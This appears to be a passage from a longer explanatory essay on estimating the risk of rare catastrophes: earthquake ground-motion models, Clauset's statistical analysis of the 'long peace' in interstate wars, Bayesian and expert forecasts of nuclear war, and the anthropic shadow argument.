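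Hazard analysts have done the same, on a much larger scale, with the strength of shaking. A ground-motion model uses an earthquake's magnitude, its distance and the type of soil to predict how hard the ground will shake. Recordings scatter around the prediction, often by a factor of about two. Traditional models treat all of this scatter as aleatory. They rely on the ergodic assumption, which is that the variation among many places in a few earthquakes is the same as the variation at one place over many earthquakes.

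The assumption is convenient because no single site has recorded many great earthquakes. But part of the scatter repeats. A basin of soft sediment may amplify every earthquake, and a certain stretch of crust may weaken all the waves that cross it. Non-ergodic models therefore split the scatter:

ln(shaking) = average prediction + source effect + path effect + site effect + remainder

The first three effects are fixed features of a region, so analysts can learn them from recordings of small earthquakes. Only the remainder counts as chance. Lavrentiadis, Abrahamson and Kuehn built a model of this kind for California and reported an aleatory standard deviation about 30 to 40 percent smaller than that of the matching ergodic model. Reducing the standard deviation by a third reduces the aleatory variance by about 56 percent.

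Suppose, for example, that the scatter has a standard deviation of 0.7 on the natural logarithmic scale, which is a factor of two. An earthquake then has a 2.4 percent chance of shaking a site more than four times as hard as predicted. Now suppose that a non-ergodic model cuts the standard deviation by a third.

| What analysts know about the site | Chance of more than four times the predicted shaking |
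|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the usual prediction | 2.4% |
| Local effects make shaking 1.7 times stronger | 3.2% |
| Local effects cancel out | 0.15% |
| Local effects make shaking 1.7 times weaker | 0.002% |

For a site with no recordings, an analyst must average over all the possible local effects, which again gives 2.4 percent. Only the label on the uncertainty has changed, as it did when seepage sensors went on sale for Ruth's dams. An analyst who used the smaller scatter without adding the unknown local effects would underestimate the danger by a factor of about 16. In the model for California, too, epistemic uncertainty was greater in remote areas, far from recording stations and past earthquakes.

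The new label is still useful at such a site because it identifies what to measure. A few years of recordings from small earthquakes could show whether the site belongs in the second or fourth row of the table.

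## Forecasting large wars and nuclear war from a long quiet record

Seismologists can learn about great earthquakes from small ones and from the slow sinking of a harbour. Forecasters of war have no comparable way to measure the strain between two countries, so they depend mostly on the historical record. Many scholars call the period since 1945 the long peace because large wars between states have been fairly rare, especially compared with the 30 years before. Such wars may have become less likely, or the underlying rate may never have changed and the world may have been lucky.

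### A constant rate of war since 1823

*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) tested whether luck could explain the pattern. It used the Correlates of War project's list of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The list covers states of every size, not only great powers.

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, explains the model, which goes back to the British meteorologist and pacifist Lewis Fry Richardson. New wars begin as a Poisson process, about one every 1.91 years. Their sizes follow a power law, so the chance that a war kills at least x people is

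P(size ≥ x) ∝ x^(−(α − 1))

Clauset estimates α at 1.53 for wars with more than 7,061 battle deaths, so the chance that a war reaches a given size falls by about 70 percent with each tenfold increase in that size. This very heavy tail, like that of the Ahr's floods, produces long runs of small wars with an occasional enormous one. Neither the rate nor the tail changes over time.

Clauset counted a war as large if it was in the top quarter by size, which means at least 26,625 battle deaths.

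| Period | Large wars | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 only | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

To see how unusual this is, Clauset simulated many alternative histories that kept the real starting dates of the 95 wars but gave each war a size drawn at random from the real sizes. About 62 percent of these histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as 1940 to 2003, and 11 percent contained one as violent as 1914 to 1939. So a constant rate could plausibly produce either pattern. Clauset then extended the simulations into the future and found that the post-war pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant. Even with no large wars at all after 2003, it would become significant only a few decades sooner.

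If nothing has changed, another war as deadly as the Second World War, with its 16.6 million battle deaths, has a 43 percent chance of happening within 100 years.

The figure of 62 percent makes the long peace look more ordinary than it is, because it counts quiet periods anywhere in the 181 years, while the disputed claim is about one particular period. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, recount a similar objection to an earlier study by Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb. The economist Michael Spagat and the psychologist Steven Pinker thought it wrong to conclude that nothing had changed without comparing the years just before and just after the Second World War.

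Clauset counts 24 large wars over 181 years, with five in the last 64. If the wars had fallen at random over the whole period, the chance of five or fewer in the last 64 years would be about 10 percent. This is a good deal more suggestive than 62 percent, though it is still not significant by the usual standard, and it exaggerates the evidence because the dividing line comes straight after a cluster of large wars.

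### How long a halved rate stays hidden

Suppose that some kind of war used to occur at a rate λ, and a forecaster wants to know whether the rate has halved. Each quiet year is slightly more likely at the lower rate, and each war is twice as likely at the higher one. After t years with k wars, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of a halving by

(1/2)ᵏ × e^(λt/2)

If the rate really has halved, the forecaster should expect λt/2 wars, so the logarithm of the odds grows on average by

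(λt/2) × (1 − ln 2) ≈ 0.153 λt

A forecaster who starts with even odds must reach odds of 19 to 1 to be 95 percent confident. That takes about ln(19)/(0.153λ), or 19.2/λ, years.

| Kind of war | Old interval | New interval | Typical wait for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 26,625 battle deaths | 6.2 years | 12.4 years | about 120 years |
| As large as the Second World War | 161 years | 322 years | about 3,100 years |

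Clauset estimates that a war as large as World War II occurs on average once every 161 years. If the odds were even that this rate halved after 1945, the 81 years since then without another such war raise the probability of a halving to only 56 percent. Clauset's own test for large wars would take longer than 120 years to detect a change, partly because it compares the long peace with the average rate over the whole record, which includes the quiet decades.

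For the five large wars between 1940 and 2003, the formula multiplies the odds of a halving over no change by about 5.4, which raises a 50 percent probability to roughly 85 percent. The formula treats the old rate as known, but that rate is estimated from only 19 wars, and allowing for this lowers the probability to about 77 percent. So a forecaster can accept Clauset's finding that the change is not statistically significant and still think a halving is more likely than no change. *Forecasting* (2020) cites Cirillo and Taleb for the view that a few decades of relative peace mean "nothing statistically", which goes too far because there is some evidence of a change, though it is weak.

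Clauset does not claim to have shown that the rate is constant. The model can't rule out a change, but any change was probably not dramatic.

### Have wars become smaller?

Pinker made the best-known case for a real decline in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Pinker (2012) later summarized the history of war between great powers or developed countries as a mixture of four patterns: no cycles, "a big dose of randomness", growing destructiveness that reversed after 1945, and a long decline in the frequency and length of wars. Pinker and Clauset therefore agree that chance matters a great deal.

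Pinker's third pattern concerns the size of wars, which can change even if their frequency does not. In a blog post for the University of Oslo, the statistician Nils Lid Hjort replied to Clauset using the same 95 wars. He took the 51 wars with more than 7,061 deaths and looked for the date where the sizes of wars before and after differed most. He found 1965, early in the Vietnam War. The estimate of α is 1.45 for the 37 earlier wars and 1.93 for the 14 later ones.

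With the earlier value, a war that passes 7,061 deaths has a 3 percent chance of growing as large as the Second World War, 40 times the chance with the later value. But as on the Ahr, the shape of the tail is the hardest thing to estimate from a short record. The 14 later wars are consistent with a chance anywhere from about 0.002 to 1.3 percent.

Hjort found that a difference this large would arise by chance only 0.7 percent of the time. But that test assumes 1965 was chosen in advance, whereas Hjort had searched for the most striking date. A general test for change at any date found nothing significant, and a version designed to detect this kind of break gave 6 percent.

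Later studies dated the change differently. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled the sizes of all the wars instead of only the largest and found 1950 the most likely turning point. Hjort told Apollon, a University of Oslo magazine, that the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. Fagan and colleagues allowed for any number of changes, used two datasets that include civil wars, and found breaks around 1910 and 1950, with others in the 1830s and in 1994. *Pi-Change* (2026) found two main breaks, but it used a prior favouring the World Wars, so its agreement with the earlier studies is not fully independent.

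Some of the disagreement is about whether to measure battle deaths as a share of world population. Hjort found a significant decline by that measure. Clauset objects that the population has grown so much that dividing by it makes almost any series appear to fall, and that there is little evidence that wars grow in proportion to it.

Other evidence for the long peace comes from the causes of peace rather than from counts of wars. In Oxford Martin School's *We may be overdue a massive war, says a statistical analysis* (2018), the researcher Max Roser replied that democracy, trade and international organizations also make peace more likely, and that it would be careless to ignore them. In Bayesian terms, this is an argument about the prior, and a forecaster who finds it convincing should start with better than even odds on a decline. Clauset agrees that such causes exist, but points out that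 alliances can unravel, democracies can become autocracies and trade can shrink. He also suggests that peace among the European powers may have coincided with more war in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, which would keep the world total steady.

### The quiet years since 1949

The record is even harder to use for nuclear war, because no two nuclear-armed states have exchanged nuclear strikes. Such an exchange became possible in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, so by the end of 2026 there had been 77 quiet years. The 3/n upper bound on the yearly chance is therefore 3.9 percent.

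A Bayesian also needs a prior to get a forecast from the same 77 years. The table shows the results of updating three reasonable priors on that record. The first treats every yearly rate as equally likely. The second is the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to low rates. The third treats every order of magnitude between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 as equally likely, which suits someone who has no idea how rare such a war is.

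| Prior | Average yearly rate | 90 percent range | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rates equally likely | 1.3% | 0.07 to 3.9% | 21% |
| Jeffreys | 0.65% | 0.003 to 2.5% | 11% |
| All orders of magnitude equally likely | 0.20% | 0.001 to 1.0% | 3.5% |

The three forecasts for the next 20 years differ by a factor of six, although they use the same data. The quiet years lowered the third prior's average from 1.1 to 0.20 percent, but they only rule out high rates. If that prior's lower limit were 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 100,000, the average would fall further, to 0.12 percent, and no record of this length could show which limit is better.

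By 2026, the choice of prior made almost no difference for reactor accidents, because there had been five core melts since 1975. A single nuclear war would have a similar effect here. The three averages would become 2.6, 1.9 and 1.3 percent, so the highest would be only twice the lowest.

These calculations also assume the rate has been constant since 1949. Since then, more countries have acquired nuclear weapons, the Cold War has ended, and relations between Russia and NATO have worsened again. If the rate has changed, the effective record is shorter than 77 years.

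### What near misses add

With no wars to count, it is tempting to count near misses, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 or the false alarm of 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. As with injuries and deaths in car crashes, the forecaster can split the rate into two parts:

rate of nuclear war = rate of near misses × chance that a near miss becomes a war

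Suppose there have been ten near misses since 1949, or 0.13 a year. None became a war, so a forecaster who started by treating all chances of escalation as equally likely would now give a near miss a 1 in 12 chance of becoming one. Multiplying the yearly rate by that chance gives 1.1 percent a year, close to the 1.3 percent from the quiet years alone. If historians discovered ten more near misses, the result would be 1.2 percent. Each extra near miss raises the yearly rate but lowers the estimated chance of escalation by almost the same factor, because it too ended peacefully.

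Near misses are therefore informative only if the forecaster has some idea of how close each came to war. Suppose one analyst thinks the Cuban Missile Crisis had a 1 in 3 chance of ending in nuclear war, and another thinks 1 in 100. Averaged over 77 years, the crisis adds 0.43 percent a year to the first analyst's estimate and 0.013 percent to the second's. Analysts can't repeat the crisis to check these estimates, whereas engineers could examine a Shuttle's O-rings and test more of them.

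The fact that none of the ten near misses led to war limits how dangerous they can have been. If each had carried a 1 in 3 chance of war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten would have been under 2 percent. At 3 percent each, it would have been 74 percent. So an optimist can read the list as evidence that the safeguards work, while a pessimist can cite Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette.

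Experts disagree about this too. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked specialists how an accidental nuclear detonation before 2030 would change their forecasts of a nuclear catastrophe. About half would raise their forecasts, while roughly 15 percent of all participants would lower them, some because the shock might lead governments to take more care. If a country instead launched weapons because it wrongly believed it was under attack, the median expert's forecast would triple.

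Forecasters also disagree about how much of the danger comes from mistakes. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a forecasting project from 2022, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning that year at 0.35 percent and described an accident or false alarm as the most likely way for a conflict to turn nuclear. Some participants in Williams and colleagues' study thought accidents contribute little to the risk.

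### Asking experts and superforecasters

Williams and colleagues carried out the study for the Forecasting Research Institute. They surveyed 110 experts on nuclear weapons policy, most of whom had at least five years of experience, and 41 superforecasters, who had proven unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The median participant spent nine hours on two surveys. Separately, 401 members of the public answered a shorter version.

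The main question was how likely it is that nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045.

| Group | Median forecast | Range of the middle half |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1 to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15 to 2.3% |
| The public | 10% | 1 to 35% |

Spread evenly over the period, the experts' median is about 0.25 percent a year and the superforecasters' about 0.05 percent. These are below the averages from most of the priors above, but the forecasters' question was narrower, because it excluded nuclear exchanges that kill fewer than 10 million people. If half of all exchanges killed more than that, the three priors would give 11, 6 and 2 percent over 20 years. The experts' median is within that range and the superforecasters' is a little below it.

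Participants with high forecasts cited conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of weapons to more countries and the weakening of arms control. Those with low forecasts stressed that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and that leaders have strong reasons not to. Some also doubted that an exchange would destroy enough major cities to kill 10 million people.

The study also shows how little a forecaster should expect to learn from a few more quiet years. The median expert gave a 1 percent chance that a country would deliberately use a nuclear weapon before 2030, and would quadruple the forecast of a catastrophe if that happened. For someone with these views who starts at 5 percent, a deliberate detonation would raise the forecast to 20 percent, while its absence would lower it only to 4.85 percent. Whether China invades Taiwan would be more informative. The experts who answered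 that question gave an invasion a 25 percent chance by 2030 and thought it would multiply the risk by about 2.3. An invasion would then raise a 5 percent forecast to 11.5 percent, and its absence would lower it to 2.8 percent.

People find it hard to keep such answers consistent with the rule that today's forecast must equal the average of its possible future values. Of the 151 participants, 50 gave at least one answer that broke this rule or contradicted their written reasons, although fewer than 5 percent of all answers did.

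The sample is a more serious limitation. Most participants lived in the United States or western Europe, and very few were from eastern Europe or East Asia, where several of the most dangerous rivalries are.

### Whose forecast to trust

The experts' median is five times the superforecasters', but nobody can yet score forecasts for 2045 to see which group is better at this kind of question. Even when a nuclear forecast comes due, we may learn very little from the result. In 2005, a US survey asked 79 security experts for the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. Their median answer was 20 percent, and no attack occurred. A forecast of 2 percent would have given that outcome a probability of 98 percent, compared with 80 percent for the median expert, so the outcome multiplies the odds in favour of the lower forecast by only about 1.2.

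An alternative is to see who forecasts most accurately on questions with early answers. In 2022, the institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts about threats to humanity, over periods ranging from the near future to 2100. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

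By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate in the short run. Participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with how high they estimated long-run risks, including nuclear war, so the result doesn't favour either side.

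It also doesn't show that skill is irrelevant to long-run forecasts. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. That rule would also have done well on nuclear war in every year since 1949, but it would fail in a year when nuclear war broke out, which is when a forecast would matter most.

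Williams and colleagues tried another shortcut, asking participants to predict the median expert's answers, because in some earlier work people who predicted a group's forecasts well were also more accurate about real events. The results conflicted. The experts who were worst at predicting the median forecast of a nuclear catastrophe gave very high forecasts themselves, with a median of 25 percent. But experts who were better at predicting the group's answers about events before 2030 tended to give higher forecasts of catastrophe.

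### What disagreement measures

The gap between forecasters' probabilities is not a measure of their epistemic uncertainty. Ruth and Paul both gave 1 percent for their dams, but Paul was very unsure of the true rate. A survey that collected only their predictive probabilities would have missed his uncertainty.

Agreement can also come from a shared mistake. NASA's managers broadly agreed that the Shuttle was extremely safe. Forecasters of nuclear war have all seen the same 77 quiet years, so forecasts from 110 of them are not independent pieces of evidence.

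Disagreement among forecasters shows that the available evidence is too weak to overcome their different starting assumptions. They can disagree far more than they did in the 2045 survey. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that in March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying within a month from a Russian nuclear explosion over London. Their answers ranged from 0.02 percent to 0.000000005 percent, a factor of 4 million. Such a forecast is the product of several probabilities, such as the chances that Russia uses a nuclear weapon, attacks a NATO country, chooses Britain, strikes London and kills the person in question. If two forecasters differ by a factor of 21 on each of five steps, their final answers will differ by a factor of about 4 million.

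The result depends heavily on how such answers are combined. The highest of the eight puts their average at 0.0025 percent or more, however low the other seven are. Williams and colleagues report medians, which extreme answers hardly affect. But someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should use the average, as with the rival flood curves on the Ahr. The published quartiles imply that the experts' average is at least 6 percent, and it is probably much higher because some forecasts were very large. Choosing between the median and the average requires judging whether the most worried experts know something the others don't or are wrong.

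### Histories that nobody survives to record

Survivorship bias may be a deeper problem with a quiet record. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to count it, so every surviving observer looks back on a history without one, whether the risk was high or low. In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this the anthropic shadow. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, argues that it may lead humanity to underestimate how often natural global catastrophes occur.

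Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1 percent, and humanity has survived for 77 years. The chance of surviving that long is 93 percent at the lower risk and 46 percent at the higher. An ordinary Bayesian update therefore makes the lower risk twice as likely as the higher, and the average risk falls from 0.55 to 0.4 percent. Under the shadow argument, observers were bound to find that they had survived, so the evidence is equally likely at either risk and the average stays at 0.55 percent.

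Thomas (2024) denies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record is biased in this way. One reason to agree is that survival was not guaranteed, even though nobody would have been alive to observe the alternative. Similarly, a prisoner who survives a firing squad could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that the soldiers meant to miss.

The same reply works for disasters that are only sometimes fatal to everyone. Suppose disasters occur at a rate λ and each has a probability q of leaving no observers. Survivors see only the milder ones, which occur at the rate λ(1 − q), so it seems that they should correct their count upwards. But the probability of surviving t years with k disasters is

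[λ(1 − q)t]ᵏ e^(−λ(1 − q)t) / k! × e^(−λqt) = (1 − q)ᵏ × (λt)ᵏ e^(−λt) / k!

The first part is the chance of k mild disasters and the second is the chance of no fatal ones. On the right, q appears only in a factor that doesn't depend on λ, so that factor cancels when rates are compared using Bayes' rule, leaving the usual Poisson formula. The record looks too safe because it can't include fatal disasters, but survival is evidence for a low rate, and the two effects cancel exactly. If a forecaster takes survival for granted, the last factor on the left disappears and the estimated rate rises by a factor of 1/(1 − q). The dispute is therefore about whether to count one's own survival as evidence, and it can't be settled from the record.

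Whether the shadow argument is right hardly matters for forecasts of most nuclear wars. A war that killed 10 million people would leave more than 99.8 percent of the world's population alive to remember it, so the absence of such a war since 1949 is ordinary evidence. Even if one nuclear war in 100 would leave no survivors, a forecaster who fully accepted the argument would only have to treat the 77 quiet years as about 76, though they would have to ignore all 77 when forecasting human extinction.
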